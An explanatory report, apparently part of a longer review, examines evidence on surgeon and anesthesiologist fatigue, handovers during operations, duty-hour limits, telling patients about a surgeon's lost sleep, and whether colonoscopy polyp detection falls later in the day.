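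Surgeons absorbed in their work may not notice that they need a break. In two of the trials, surgeons tended to forget their breaks unless colleagues reminded them. Among urologists in Florida, 31 percent said they took microbreaks to reduce discomfort, and 30 percent said they ignored the discomfort, according to *Prevalence of Work-Related Pain or Discomfort Among Urologists*.

### Naps, coffee and sugar

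Breaks do not replace lost sleep, but a nap can make up for some of it. In the 1984 version of the two-process model, sleep pressure falls during sleep with a time constant of 4.2 hours, so a 30-minute nap would remove about 11 percent of it and a two-hour nap about 38 percent. These figures are only illustrative, and even a short nap may help more than they suggest. In the experiment described earlier, where people with a sleep debt lapsed more toward the end of a test, regular naps delayed that decline. None of the break trials tested naps in surgeons.

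A nap also carries a short-term risk, because people are often groggy for some minutes after waking, especially from deep sleep. Surgeons can allow time for this to pass before a planned case, but not when a patient starts to bleed.

Caffeine acts within about half an hour and does not require anyone to cover for the surgeon. However, it did not restore sleep-deprived students' accuracy in the simulator trial described earlier, and it may make a surgeon's hands less steady. Its effects last for hours, so coffee at 4 a.m. may disrupt the surgeon's sleep after the shift.

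There is less evidence that sugar helps. In *The perceived benefit of intraoperative stress modifiers for surgeons*, a single three-minute pause with a sugary drink during a simulated operation did not change cortisol, heart rate or self-rated stress, though most of the surgeons said they felt more alert. A surgeon who needs sleep during a long operation can get it only if a colleague takes over.

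## Is it safer to hand a long case to a fresh clinician?

A fresh clinician is rested but hasn't seen the first hours of the operation, and the first clinician may not pass on everything they know when handing over the patient's care. Suppose a tired clinician adds *f* to the patient's risk for each further hour they stay, *t* hours remain, and the handover itself adds *h*. Handing over lowers the patient's risk only if *f* × *t* is greater than *h*, so it's rarely worth relieving someone 20 minutes before the end.

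Researchers have tried to estimate *h* many times, mostly for anesthesiologists, who hand over much more often than surgeons do. *Enhancing Physician Satisfaction and Patient Safety Through an Artificial Intelligence–Driven Scheduling System* reports that anesthesiologists hand over in 2 to 40 percent of operations, depending on the study. There is no good estimate of *f*.

### What the newcomer needs to know

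An anesthesiologist who takes over needs to know the patient's illnesses and allergies, which drugs the patient has had and when the next doses are due, how much blood the patient has lost, and whether the breathing tube was hard to place. In HospiMedica's *Anesthesiologist Handoffs Affect Post-Surgical Outcomes*, the anesthesiologist Philip Jones says that a patient could die from lack of oxygen if the tube comes out too early and the first anesthesiologist hasn't passed on what they know about it.

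Other knowledge is harder to put into words. After three hours, an anesthesiologist may know that this patient's blood pressure drops whenever the surgeon lifts the liver, and how much of a drug brings it back. Sun, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Association Between Handover of Anesthesiology Care and 1-Year Mortality Among Adults*, note that a replacement often has little time to gain this intuitive grasp of the patient. (Louise Sun, who led this work, is not the Sun who studied surgeons' night work.)

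Staff also leave out basic facts during handovers. At a veterans' hospital in Lexington, Kentucky, auditors watched surgical technicians hand over to one another. The technicians mentioned 34.4 percent of the critical items, according to the American College of Surgeons. The hospital put a checklist on the wall of every operating room, including sponges, needles, implants and anything hidden from view inside the patient. Technicians then mentioned 98.2 percent of the items, in an average of 69 seconds. The first audit covered only 23 operations and did not measure harm to patients.

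### What hospital records show

Saager, Hesler and colleagues (2014), in *Intraoperative Transitions of Anesthesia Care*, analyzed 135,810 non-cardiac operations at the Cleveland Clinic. Anesthesia staff handed over care at least once in 39 percent of them. The share of patients who died in the hospital or had a major complication was 8.8 percent with no handover, 11.6 percent with one, and 21.2 percent with four or more.

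Long operations have more handovers and more complications, so the researchers adjusted for length, starting time, diagnosis, procedure and the patient's health. After these adjustments, each handover raised the odds of a bad outcome by 8 percent (odds ratio 1.08, interval 1.05 to 1.10). Handovers between attending anesthesiologists looked about as harmful as those between residents or nurses, so experience did not seem to make up for having missed the start of the case.

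In Ontario, anesthesiologists bill the province under a special code when they permanently take over a case. Jones and others (2018) used this code to find handovers among 313,066 adults who had types of major surgery that usually take at least two hours. Handovers occurred in 5,941 cases (1.9 percent). Within 30 days, 44 percent of patients with a handover had died, returned to the hospital or had a major complication, compared with 29 percent of those without one. Statistical adjustment reduced the gap to 6.8 percentage points, which would mean one more patient harmed for every 15 handovers if the handovers caused the difference.

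Sun and colleagues used the same code to study 102,156 heart operations in Ontario. Again, 1.9 percent had a handover. After adjustment, 4.2 percent of patients with a handover died within 30 days, compared with 2.2 percent of the others. After a year, the figures were 8.0 and 4.9 percent. The two Ontario studies overlap, because about 53,000 of Jones's patients had heart surgery.

The table shows how many percentage points worse patients did after a handover. The adjusted figure for Saager is calculated from the odds ratio.

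| Study | Outcome | Raw gap | Adjusted gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saager and colleagues, one handover | Death or major complication in the hospital | 2.8 | 0.6 |
| Jones and others | Death, readmission or major complication within 30 days | 14.1 | 6.8 (4.5 to 9.1) |
| Jones and others | Death within 30 days | 2.6 | 1.2 (0.5 to 2.0) |
| Sun and colleagues | Death within 30 days | 4.7 | about 2 |

Adjustment removed more than half of every gap, and might have removed more with better records. The Ontario patients with handovers differed greatly from the rest. In Jones's study, 42 percent of patients with handovers were urgent or emergency cases, compared with 27 percent of the others. The median operation lasted 275 minutes with a handover and 180 without.

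Two details in the heart study also make it doubtful that handovers caused all the extra deaths. Disabling complications, such as severe strokes and new heart failure, were no more common after a handover (hazard ratio at one year 0.89, interval 0.70 to 1.13), though lost information ought to cause these as well as deaths. Handovers were also linked to deaths only in operations that started during regular working hours. Many of those handovers probably happened because the operation ran past the end of the working day, which is often a sign of trouble. But the same result would appear if handovers at night helped by relieving anesthesiologists who were more tired.

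### A randomized trial

The HandiCAP trial avoided the problem of sicker patients by assigning handovers at random. *Effect of Intraoperative Handovers of Anesthesia Care on Mortality* (Meersch, Weiss and colleagues, 2022) reports results for 1,817 patients enrolled at 12 German centers. All had serious illnesses and were due to have major surgery lasting at least two hours. The trial compared patients whose first clinician stayed with patients whose anesthesia was completely taken over by another clinician. Anesthesia lasted a median of 267 minutes, and the first handover came after a median of 144 minutes.

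Within 30 days, 268 of 891 patients with a handover (30 percent) had died, returned to the hospital or had a serious complication, compared with 284 of 881 without one (32 percent, though the published summary gives 33). The estimated difference was 2.5 percentage points in favor of handovers, with an interval from 6.8 points better to 1.9 points worse. Nineteen patients with a handover died, compared with 30 without one, but that difference could be chance.

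The trial therefore contradicts the Ontario estimate of 6.8 points, and even the lower end of that estimate's interval, 4.5 points. It is consistent with Saager's much smaller estimate, because an 8 percent increase in odds would raise a 32 percent risk by about 1.7 points, just inside the trial's upper limit. A trial would need about 24,000 patients to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an increase that small.

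### Why the trial and the records disagree

The most likely reason is that anesthesiologists more often hand over cases that are already going badly. All three record studies adjusted for the length of the operation, but this does not fully solve the problem. An operation planned for five hours and one planned for three that ran into difficulty can both last five hours. The second is more likely to outlast the anesthesiologist's shift, and its patient is more likely to have complications.

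Suppose a hospital does 2,000 five-hour operations, of which 1,000 go to plan and 1,000 overrun. Complications follow 20 percent of the operations that go to plan and 40 percent of those that overran. Anesthesiologists hand over 10 of the operations that go to plan and 40 of those that overrun. Suppose also that handovers do no harm.

| | Operations | Complications |
|---|---|---|
| With a handover | 50 | 18 (36%) |
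| Without a handover | 1,950 | 582 (30%) |

In this invented example, handovers appear to add six percentage points of risk, close to the adjusted gap in Ontario, even though every operation lasted equally long. The true difference in risk between the two kinds of operation may be smaller, but no one could have distinguished them using the billing records.

If selection explains the link, the link should be weakest in hospitals where handovers are routine, because exceptional cases make up a smaller share of handovers there. The studies listed in *Does intraoperative anesthesia handovers associated with adverse outcomes?* (Zou, Chen and Zhang, 2026) roughly fit this. In a set of American heart operations, 8.5 percent had a handover, and the odds of death were 16 percent higher with one. In a large study of other surgery, by Saha and Segal, 40 percent had a handover, and the odds of death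 or a complication were 9 percent higher. This pattern could also arise because staff who hand over often are better at it. An exception is the Chinese hospital in *Impact of intraoperative anesthesia handover on major adverse cardiovascular events* (Zhang, Zhou and Li, 2025), where a third of chest-surgery patients had a handover and those patients had 24 percent higher odds of a serious heart problem within a week (interval 3 to 50 percent).

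Zou and colleagues combined eight studies and concluded that handovers raise the risk of death or complications by 44 percent. This figure is hard to believe because most of the eight had adjusted estimates between an 11 percent decrease and a 23 percent increase, and an average of those cannot be 44 percent. The reviewers seem to have pooled unadjusted figures, which would not account for differences in how difficult the cases were.

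Handovers in HandiCAP may also have been safer than those in Ontario. In a talk summarized by Rethinking Clinical Trials, an American seminar series, the trial's leader said the researchers told clinicians what information to pass on, but not how. A clinician who knows a handover is coming can prepare for it and choose a quiet moment. In Germany, an attending anesthesiologist supervises three or four operating rooms and may already know the patient. In Ontario, one anesthesiologist usually looks after one patient alone, so more knowledge of the patient leaves with that person.

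The trial included no operations at night or on weekends, and most handovers came within a few hours of the start, when few of the outgoing clinicians were likely to be exhausted. It is good evidence that a planned daytime handover does no great harm, but it provides little evidence of how much a patient gains when a rested anesthesiologist replaces one who has been awake all night.

### Leaving for a short break

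A relief break differs from a handover because the first clinician comes back, usually within 15 to 30 minutes, and still knows the case. For this reason, Saager and colleagues did not count absences under 40 minutes by residents and nurses as handovers.

Breaks may even help. Zou and colleagues list a study by Terekhov and others of 140,754 patients at an American university hospital, in which permanent handovers were not clearly linked to bad outcomes, while breaks were associated with 7 percent lower odds of death or a major complication (confidence interval 2 to 11 percent). Rest could explain this, but so could timing, since an anesthesiologist is unlikely to take a break while a patient is bleeding.

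The clinician who takes over may also notice something the first clinician missed. Sun and colleagues cite interviews with 91 American anesthesiologists, published in 1982, in which a relieving anesthesiologist was involved in about 9 percent of preventable errors. In 29 percent of those cases, the reliever discovered the error or its cause. People remember a dramatic rescue better than a detail that nobody passed on, so the interviews can't show whether relief prevents more errors than it causes.

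Timing a handoff well takes little effort. The University of Toledo's *Intra operative hand off communication*, a hospital policy, requires staff to consult the attending surgeon about timing before a planned break. A surgeon about to clamp the aorta can then ask the anesthesiologist to wait ten minutes.

### Do checklists make handovers safer?

If handovers harm patients because information gets lost, a checklist should reduce the harm. Saha and Segal tested this at an American hospital system with an electronic tool that summarizes the patient's medicines, blood loss, events during anesthesia, the outgoing clinician's concerns and the recovery plan. Atrium Health Wake Forest Baptist's *Quality Improvement Initiative Increased Patient Safety and Reduced Adverse Effects During Handovers* (2023) reports that staff used the tool in about 30 percent of handovers at first and 90 percent later,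 and that the extra risk linked to handovers fell over the same period. Other changes at the hospitals could also have lowered the risk, and Segal called for a randomized trial.

Two trials set out to test more structured handovers between anesthesia clinicians during surgery. Cleveland Clinic's *Intraoperative Anesthesia Care Transition Checklist* compared usual handovers with a checklist that a computer had mostly filled in. The investigators ended it early, and its registry entry lists 7,348 patients but no results. *Improving Surgical Patient Outcomes Through Implementation of a SemiStructured Intraoperative Anesthesia Handoff*, a trial in Houston with a target of 4,500 patients, began in November 2024 and was due to finish in May 2026. Its registry entry still listed it as recruiting.

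Both trials look too small to show whether checklists reduce the harm of handovers. If Saager's estimate is right, detecting the benefit of a checklist that removed *all* of that harm would take at least the 24,000 patients calculated above, and more in hospitals where complications are rarer. A null result in Houston would therefore not show that checklists are useless. A hospital could still reasonably adopt one, since a handover that takes about a minute and covers nearly everything has little obvious downside.

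### When surgeons take over from each other

No study seems to have compared patients whose tired surgeon handed over partway through an operation with patients whose surgeon carried on. Ryan and McNamara (2025) looked at surgical handovers in general, most of which take place outside the operating room. In *Enhancing the quality of surgical care through improved patient handover processes*, they describe the evidence as deficient and find no gold standard after 20 years of guidance.

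The anesthesia results are a poor guide to handovers between surgeons. An anesthesiologist leaves a detailed chart of drugs and vital signs, but a surgeon usually leaves no such record of the dissection. The replacement can see the wound but may not know which vessel the first surgeon has already tied, or where the bowel tore slightly and needs another look. A handover is probably safest between stages of the operation. In pancreas surgery, for example, a rested surgeon could take over once the specimen is out and start the delicate joins.

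Some very long operations already include a planned change of surgeons. In head and neck cancer, one team often removes the tumor and another rebuilds the jaw or throat. The teams divide the work mainly because it needs different skills, so comparing two teams with one would not isolate the effect of rest.

Most research on two-surgeon operations is about surgeons who work side by side. *Specialty Impact on Patient Outcomes* describes a program in Seattle for adults with severe spinal deformities, in which a neurosurgeon and an orthopedic surgeon operated together. Complications fell, but the hospital had also introduced a conference to screen patients and a protocol for managing bleeding, either of which could explain the improvement.

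A second surgeon does not always save time. In *Operation time and outcomes in distal radius fracture fixation*, a study of 163 operations for broken wrists, operations averaged 101 minutes with two surgeons and 89 with one. Many of the pairs included a beginner. With the least experienced surgeons excluded, the difference was no longer significant, but the pairs were still no faster.

A second surgeon may help more in larger operations. *Optimizing Surgery for Idiopathic Scoliosis* compared 24 children whose curved spines were straightened by two young attending surgeons with 24 similar children who had one senior surgeon. Operations averaged 232 minutes with two surgeons and 327 with one. Blood loss averaged 421 milliliters with two surgeons and 989 with one, but it varied widely in the one-surgeon group, so a few very bloody operations may have raised that average. The pairs also used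 more screws, so the technique differed too. Two children in the one-surgeon group and none in the two-surgeon group had complications around the time of the operation, far too few to compare safety.

Finishing an hour and a half sooner would spare both surgeons some fatigue, and either could pause while the other continued. But two surgeons working for 232 minutes use 464 minutes of surgeons' time, 42 percent more than one surgeon needed alone.

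## Should attending surgeons' hours be limited, and should patients be told about lost sleep?

Replacing a tired surgeon is easier before an operation starts than halfway through. Limits on working hours could keep tired surgeons from starting, but in the US they cover residents and not attending surgeons. Some doctors would require a surgeon who has been up all night to tell the patient, who could then postpone the operation.

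### Who has a limit?

The Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education (ACGME) limits the working hours of American residents. Its current rules, *Common Program Requirements (Residency) including FAQs* (2026), cap them at 80 a week, averaged over four weeks, so a resident can work 100 hours one week and 60 the next. One shift can last 24 hours, plus up to four more for teaching and handing over patients. Programs must not give residents new patients during those extra hours.

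For attending surgeons who teach, the rules require programs only to educate them about their duty to be rested and fit for work. The table compares these rules with those for doctors in the European Union and for American airline pilots.

| Group | Hours per week | Longest duty | Rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| US residents | 80, averaged over four weeks | 24 hours, plus 4 for handover and teaching | 14 hours after 24 hours on call in the hospital |
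| US attending surgeons | No national limit | No national limit | No national minimum |
| Doctors employed in the EU | 48, usually averaged over up to four months | No direct limit | 11 hours in every 24, or equivalent rest later |
| US airline pilots (crew of two) | 60 hours of flight duty in any seven days | 9 to 14 hours | 10 hours before each duty |

The European limits come from the Working Time Directive of 2003, which also covers fully qualified surgeons if a hospital employs them. Countries can let individual doctors opt out of the 48-hour week. Hospitals can also delay the daily rest if they make up for it afterwards, so 24-hour duties still exist.

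The pilots' limits, which took effect for passenger airlines in 2014, depend on the number of flights and the time of day. Pilots who start shortly after midnight get the shortest limit, nine hours, because they will be working against their body clocks. The residents' 24-hour limit is the same whenever the shift begins.

ACGME's *Common Program Requirements (Residency)* (2026), a draft posted for comment in September, would cut residents' time off after 24 hours of call from 14 hours to 12, starting in July 2028. It would keep the 80-hour weekly work limit.

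Many attending surgeons set themselves no strict limit on their hours. *Surgeons' late-night work doesn't cause patients harm, study says* (Gillespie, 2015) describes a small survey in which only 55 of 136 surgeons kept to 30 continuous hours or less. Nobody in the US routinely records attending surgeons' hours, so hospitals would have to record them before they could enforce a limit.

### The FIRST trial

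The largest experiments on doctors' hours involved residents. In the FIRST trial (Flexibility in Duty Hour Requirements for Surgical Trainees), published in 2016, researchers randomly assigned surgical residency programs to standard or flexible rules. *Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education Work Hour Requirements*, by Lark, Airhart and colleagues, gives the number of programs as 119. The flexible programs could waive the limits on shift length and the minimum time off between shifts, but both groups kept the 80-hour weekly limit.

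Patients' outcomes under the flexible rules were "non-inferior", which means any extra harm was smaller than a margin the researchers set in advance. A similar trial in 63 internal medicine programs had the same result. In 2017, ACGME dropped its 16-hour limit on shifts for first-year residents, partly because of these trials. Lark and colleagues wrote their review for ACGME, and one of them led the FIRST trial.

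The trial can't show whether attending surgeons need limits, because it changed only the residents' hours. The attending surgeons who supervised them had no limits in either group and could correct a tired resident's mistakes. The trial also didn't test work weeks longer than 80 hours, which attending surgeons are free to work.

The residents' schedules may not have differed much either. Those in flexible programs used the extra freedom only once or twice a month, mostly to look after patients. If one shift in ten ran long and complications were 20 percent more common on those shifts, the overall complication rate would rise by only 2 percent, which a trial could easily miss.

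In a third trial, ROSTERS, limiting the shifts of pediatric residents in six intensive care units to about 16 hours led to more serious errors than shifts of 24 hours or more, although the residents slept more and performed better on tests when their shifts were shorter. The increase in errors was greatest where each resident had more patients. An earlier randomized trial had instead found 36 percent more serious errors on the long shifts. Shorter hours probably help only if the hospital hires enough people to cover the work, and the same would be true for attending surgeons.

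Limits could still protect the doctors themselves. Residents were 2.7 times as likely to crash on the drive home after sleeping an average of 2.6 hours in the previous 24 as they were after shifts that let them sleep normally. Attending surgeons drive home too, but taking a taxi would avoid that risk without limiting their hours.

### The case for telling the patient

*Sleep Deprivation, Elective Surgical Procedures, and Informed Consent* (Nurok, Czeisler and Lehmann, 2010) opens with a surgeon who is called at 11 p.m. to see a patient with severe abdominal pain. The surgeon operates on the patient's bowel and finishes in time for morning rounds, without having slept. At 9 a.m. the surgeon is due to perform a planned colostomy (bringing the bowel out through the abdominal wall) on another patient.

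Under ACGME's rules, a resident at the end of a 24-hour shift could not take on a 9 a.m. patient, but an attending surgeon who had worked all night could. Hospitals often justify long hours by saying that a tired doctor who knows the patient is better than a rested stranger, but that argument doesn't apply when the surgeon spent the night treating someone else.

Nurok and colleagues would prefer hospitals to ban elective operations by surgeons who have just lost a night's sleep, and to rebook the patients quickly. Surgeons whose nights on call are busy should have no elective operations scheduled for the next day. A rural surgeon who is always on call but seldom called in can't plan that way, so the hospital should make rescheduling easy or at least require the patient's consent again.

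Nurok and colleagues propose that a surgeon who has lost sleep explain the possible impairment and the added risk, then let the patient go ahead, postpone or choose another surgeon. A patient who went ahead would sign a form that day in front of a witness. They accept that this could burden patients and damage their trust, but think it may be necessary until hospitals take responsibility themselves.

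In most American jurisdictions, surgeons must disclose the risks that a reasonable patient would consider important. In a 2013 debate with the surgeon Carlos Pellegrini, the sleep researcher Charles Czeisler argued that these risks include a surgeon's sleepless night, just as they would include impairment from alcohol or illness (Czeisler, Pellegrini and Sade, *Should Sleep-Deprived Surgeons Be Prohibited From Operating Without Patients' Consent?*). He made an exception for emergencies, when surgeons can often operate without consent.

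The Sleep Research Society has endorsed a model law that would require disclosure from doctors who have been awake for more than 22 of the previous 24 hours. This threshold would miss most tired surgeons. The trauma surgeons Coleman and colleagues tracked slept an average of 3.67 hours on call, so they were awake for about 20 of the 24 hours, which is below the threshold.

### What patients say they want

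In a national poll that Czeisler cited, 86 percent of respondents said they would be likely to feel anxious about their safety if they learned that their surgeon had been on duty for 24 hours, and 70 percent said they would be likely to ask for a different surgeon. In another survey, cited by Nurok and colleagues, 80 percent said they would ask for a different doctor.

These answers show that patients care whether their surgeon has slept, but not what they would do on the morning of an operation. Asking for a replacement in a poll has no consequences, but by that morning patients have fasted, arranged time off work and perhaps waited months, and the other surgeon may be a stranger.

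Many people also overestimate the danger. In the poll Czeisler cited, 60 percent thought the operation was unlikely to go well. In Sun's study of daytime operations after night work, about 94 percent of patients avoided death and major complications, whether or not the surgeon had operated the night before. People who knew this might answer differently.

### The surgeons' reply

Three leaders of the American College of Surgeons, including Pellegrini, replied to Nurok and colleagues in the same issue. They agreed that lost sleep could be a problem, but wanted surgeons to learn about fatigue and then decide for themselves whether they were fit to operate. They wrote that compulsory disclosure would remove "the necessary judgmental latitude surgeons should possess".

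In the debate, Pellegrini added that a surgeon who feels unfit already has a duty not to operate, so it makes no sense to ask the patient's permission. He called it inhumane to raise the subject just before an operation, when patients are most vulnerable and must choose between a surgeon they trust and one they have never met. He also asked where disclosure would end, since a sick child, money worries or a failing marriage can also distract a surgeon.

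His strongest argument was that a consent form makes patients responsible for a risk they are the least able to judge. Airlines follow rules that keep tired crews from flying, rather than asking passengers to consent. If a sleepless night clearly endangers patients, the hospital should forbid the operation even if the patient has signed a form.

The American College of Surgeons' *Statement on Peak Performance and Management of Fatigue* (2014) also objects to strict regulation of hours, calling it impractical and possibly harmful to patients because it would reduce continuity of care and increase handovers. The statement holds hospitals jointly responsible for preventing fatigue.

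The worry about handovers is reasonable for a patient already under the surgeon's care, but weaker before an elective operation, when a replacement has time to examine the patient and read the notes. Delaying the operation can do more harm than handing it over. A week's wait matters little for most hernias, but there may be no free slot on the next week's list for a patient with cancer.

The two sides disagree less than they appear to in their articles. Pellegrini also thought that surgeons with very demanding nights on call should have no elective cases the next day. Robert Sade, who introduced and closed the debate, sided with him against the form and wanted the hospital and the surgical team to share the decision.

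### What would the form say?

A consent form needs an estimate of the added risk, and the advocates of disclosure give two. Nurok and colleagues put the increase in complications at 83 percent, and Czeisler later put it at 170 percent. Both figures come from Rothschild's comparison of doctors who had more than six hours to sleep with those who had less, which, for the reasons given earlier, is weak evidence.

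Patients given a form based on Sun's study would read that a surgeon's night work made no measurable difference but could add up to half a percentage point of risk. This would hardly help them decide, and it might frighten some into a delay that harms them more than the surgeon's fatigue would.

But the surgeon in Nurok's example had not slept at all, and the outcome studies included few such surgeons. An accurate form would have to state that nobody knows how much a sleepless night adds to the risk. Some patients would reasonably want to avoid an unknown risk if they could reschedule, and Czeisler's legal test is based on what matters to patients rather than on what researchers have proved.

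Disclosure is most useful when the risk is too uncertain to justify a ban and the operation is easy to postpone. It is much less useful if the only alternative is a two-month wait. In either case, a patient who asks how the surgeon slept should get an honest answer, and Nurok and colleagues would encourage patients to ask.

### Can surgeons judge their own fatigue?

The College's first reply depends on surgeons knowing when they are unfit, but the College conceded in its own 2014 statement that people often misjudge how sleepy they are. The American Society of Anesthesiologists (2014) says that people find it extremely difficult to identify their own impairment. It cites an experiment in which people on short sleep performed steadily worse for two weeks but stopped noticing the decline after the first two days.

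The Dutch residents, by contrast, rated themselves as more impaired after a single night on call than their test scores suggested. Self-assessment may therefore work better after one bad night than in the second week of sleeping five hours a night.

Surgeons' accounts of their own work are also inconsistent. In *Self-reported surgeon health behaviours*, nearly all surgeons said they performed well when not on call, and fewer said they did when on call. Even the lower on-call ratings did not match how much the surgeons said fatigue affected their work and led to errors.

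Surgeons who know they are tired still have reasons to operate. Nurok and colleagues point out that a surgeon who cancels may lose income, give up cases to colleagues and reveal something private. The hospital may lose money on an empty operating room.

Nancy Baxter, who co-wrote the Ontario study of elective operations, thinks that experienced surgeons know how to pace themselves, and that people who become surgeons tend to cope better with lost sleep than other doctors (Emery, 2015, *Surgeon Performance Unaffected by Fatigue from Overnight Work*). Her team also found no consistent sign of harm to patients whose doctors had done at least two procedures the night before. But she warned surgeons not to treat the results as permission to operate however tired they are, and said they should cancel cases if necessary.

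According to the American Society of Anesthesiologists, no test or device can predict when a tired doctor's clinical work will suffer, so a hospital can't easily use one to replace a surgeon's judgment of their own fatigue. Counting hours awake is crude, but it doesn't depend on how tired the surgeon feels.

### Free mornings and backup surgeons

Some hospitals already forbid elective operations after a night on call. The number of operating days lost depends mainly on how many surgeons share the nights. If four surgeons take turns, one of them is post-call every weekday, so the group loses a quarter of its elective operating days, compared with a twelfth for a group of 12. Groups can lose fewer by moving outpatient clinics to post-call days.

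Using a standby surgeon loses less operating time, because the day's operations go ahead as planned unless the first surgeon has lost sleep overnight. In Sun's 20 hospitals, a standby would have had to step in for only 2.6 percent of daytime operations, the share that followed night operating by the same surgeon. But a surgeon with the right skills has to be available every morning, which a small hospital may not manage.

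In March 2026 the American College of Surgeons (2026) released its first national framework of workplace standards for surgeons. The College recommends limits on the frequency and intensity of on-call duties, along with flexibility after a heavy night, which it describes as a safety measure for patients rather than a perk for surgeons. Hospitals can write the standards into contracts but don't have to. According to the College, emergency physicians, anesthesiologists and some acute care surgeons already have similar standards.

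Policies also need to make it safe to speak up. The American Society of Anesthesiologists wants staff to be able to report their own fatigue, or a colleague's, without fear of reprisal. Pellegrini would let any member of the team stop an operation, even after it has begun. A nurse may see that a surgeon is struggling before the surgeon does, but is unlikely to say so if they could lose their job for it.

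Le and colleagues propose standard guidelines for hospitals worldwide. Surgeons would get enough time off to sleep at least six hours before elective operations, and would have at least 11 hours between duties. Hospitals would keep lists of backup surgeons, monitor fatigue with questionnaires or wearable devices, and postpone elective cases when a surgeon was too tired. Surgeons would also sleep longer before an expected night of work, and those who had lost a lot of sleep would tell their patients.

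The evidence for the six-hour figure is poor. Le and colleagues write that surgeons who sleep less than six hours are 2.7 times as likely to have complications, and that those who get six hours or more still have a 170 percent higher risk. A 170 percent increase is the same as a 2.7-fold risk, so the paper seems to have reported Rothschild's finding twice, the second time for the wrong group.

A time-off rule is workable, but a rule based on actual sleep would be very disruptive. In the Canadian heart unit that Chu and colleagues studied, surgeons had slept six hours or less before 1,678 of 4,047 operations, or 41 percent. In almost all of these, the surgeon had slept three to six hours, and patients did no worse. Postponing them would have caused long delays for little apparent benefit. A hospital could reasonably start with surgeons who have been up most of the night, since there are far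 fewer of them and the evidence that they are safe is weakest.

In France, the argument is about the length of a single shift. Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Anesthésie-réanimation* reports that in September 2026 Snphare, a union of anesthesiologists, demanded that anesthesiologists who have worked since 8 a.m. not also cover the night. The union calls 24-hour shifts harmful to doctors and patients, and cites an American study that linked long shifts to more deaths. Meeting its demand would require a second anesthesiologist for the night and a handover every evening. This would be easier to arrange for anesthesiologists than for surgeons, who seldom hand over partway through a case.

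## Do endoscopists find fewer polyps as the day goes on, and do AI aids help?

Colonoscopy offers a finer measure of a doctor's attention than deaths and complications after surgery do. An endoscopist guides a flexible camera to the far end of the large bowel, then withdraws it over several minutes while searching the video for polyps, which are growths in the lining, often only a few millimeters wide. Many endoscopists do this all day, and every case produces a result.

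The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma, a polyp that can turn into cancer. Many patients have no adenomas, so finding none in one patient is weak evidence of a miss. But if the rate falls over hundreds of similar patients, the endoscopist is probably missing more. The rate doesn't reflect every miss, because finding one of a patient's three adenomas counts the same as finding all three.

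*AI and Polyp Detection During Colonoscopy* reports that in trials that examined patients twice in a row, endoscopists working without software assistance missed 35.3 percent of adenomas on the first examination. A missed adenoma may have years to grow before the next examination. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment of the Role of Artificial Intelligence*, cite a study in which each percentage-point increase in the adenoma detection rate was associated with a 3 percent lower risk of cancer between examinations. By that figure, a rate four points lower would mean about 13 percent more of these cancers. This is only a rough guide to the effect of lower detection in the afternoon, because the estimate is based on overall detection rates.

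### Morning, afternoon and the ninth case

In *Adenomas are detected more often in morning than in afternoon colonoscopy* (2009), Sanaka and others reviewed 3,619 colonoscopies. Endoscopists found adenomas in 29.3 percent of morning patients and 25.3 percent of afternoon patients, and the rate tended to fall with each hour. Chan and others studied 477 patients at a veterans' hospital the same year. Endoscopists there found 27 percent more polyps per patient in colonoscopies that started by 8:30 a.m. than in later ones, according to HealthDay's *Early Morning Colonoscopies May Find More Polyps* (2009).

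Two years later, Lee, Iskander and others counted how many procedures the endoscopist had already done that day. NEJM Clinician reports that in 1,083 colonoscopies by 28 endoscopists, polyp detection fell by 5.4 percent with each procedure already done and by 4.6 percent with each hour.

Larger studies found little or no decline. Lee, Jensen and colleagues (2017), in *Endoscopist Fatigue Estimates and Colonoscopic Adenoma Detection in a Large Community-Based Setting*, analyzed 76,445 colonoscopies by 126 doctors. The odds of finding an adenoma were about the same in the afternoon as in the morning (odds ratio 0.99, interval 0.96 to 1.03). If the morning rate was 30 percent, the lower limit would put the afternoon rate at about 29 percent, so the study rules out a drop as large as Sanaka's four points in that health system. The number of earlier procedures also made no difference, even when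 the researchers accounted for the complexity of those procedures. *Proximal Sessile Serrated Adenomas Are More Prevalent in Caucasians* reports that another study, of more than 100,000 screening colonoscopies, found advanced growths slightly more often in the afternoon.

Marcondes, Gourevitch and colleagues (2018), in *Adenoma Detection Rate Falls at the End of the Day*, found a decline only from a doctor's ninth case of the day onward. In 86,624 colonoscopies, the adenoma detection rate was 29.9 percent for the first four cases, 30.2 percent for the next four and 27.2 percent after that. This is compatible with the null result from Lee and colleagues, whose doctors did a median of six procedures a day and would seldom have reached a ninth.

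### Full days and half days

Comparing doctors who work only in the afternoon with colleagues who have been working since morning separates the effect of the time of day from that of the work already done. Gurudu and others made this comparison in 2011. Doctors on full-day schedules found polyps in 26 percent of morning procedures and 21 percent of afternoon ones, while doctors on half-day schedules found them in about 27 percent at either time, according to *Study links physician fatigue to inaccurate colonoscopy reads* in Becker's ASC Review.

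This is the best evidence that work earlier in the day affects polyp detection, but it is not proof, because the schedules were not random and doctors who work half days may differ from those who work full days. Lu and colleagues cite other hospitals where detection held steady with three-hour shifts, 45 minutes for each colonoscopy, or six patients in a four-hour block. Those schedules reduce hurry as well as fatigue.

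### Dirty bowels, different patients, hurry or fatigue?

Stool can hide a polyp, so patients take laxatives to empty their bowels before a colonoscopy. If a hospital times the laxatives for the morning, afternoon patients' bowels may be less clean. But Sanaka and others included only patients with adequate preparation and still found a decline. Thurtle, Pullinger and colleagues (2014) report in *Colonoscopic polyp detection rate is stable throughout the workday* that endoscopists in Norwich, England, rated preparation "good" in 82 percent of afternoon patients and 59 percent of morning ones.

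The Norwich study also shows how much the mix of patients can affect detection rates. Endoscopists found polyps in 46.4 percent of morning patients, 35.9 percent of afternoon patients and 37.2 percent of evening patients. But the morning patients were older, and more than half had come through the national bowel cancer screening program, which tests stool for hidden blood, compared with only a fifth of evening patients. After adjustment for such differences, the odds ratio compared with the morning was 0.93 in the afternoon (interval 0.72 to 1.18) and 1.15 in the evening (0.82 to 1.61). These intervals are too wide to rule out a moderate decline. Endoscopists there also did at most five colonoscopies on a list and usually only one list a day, so they had less reason to tire.

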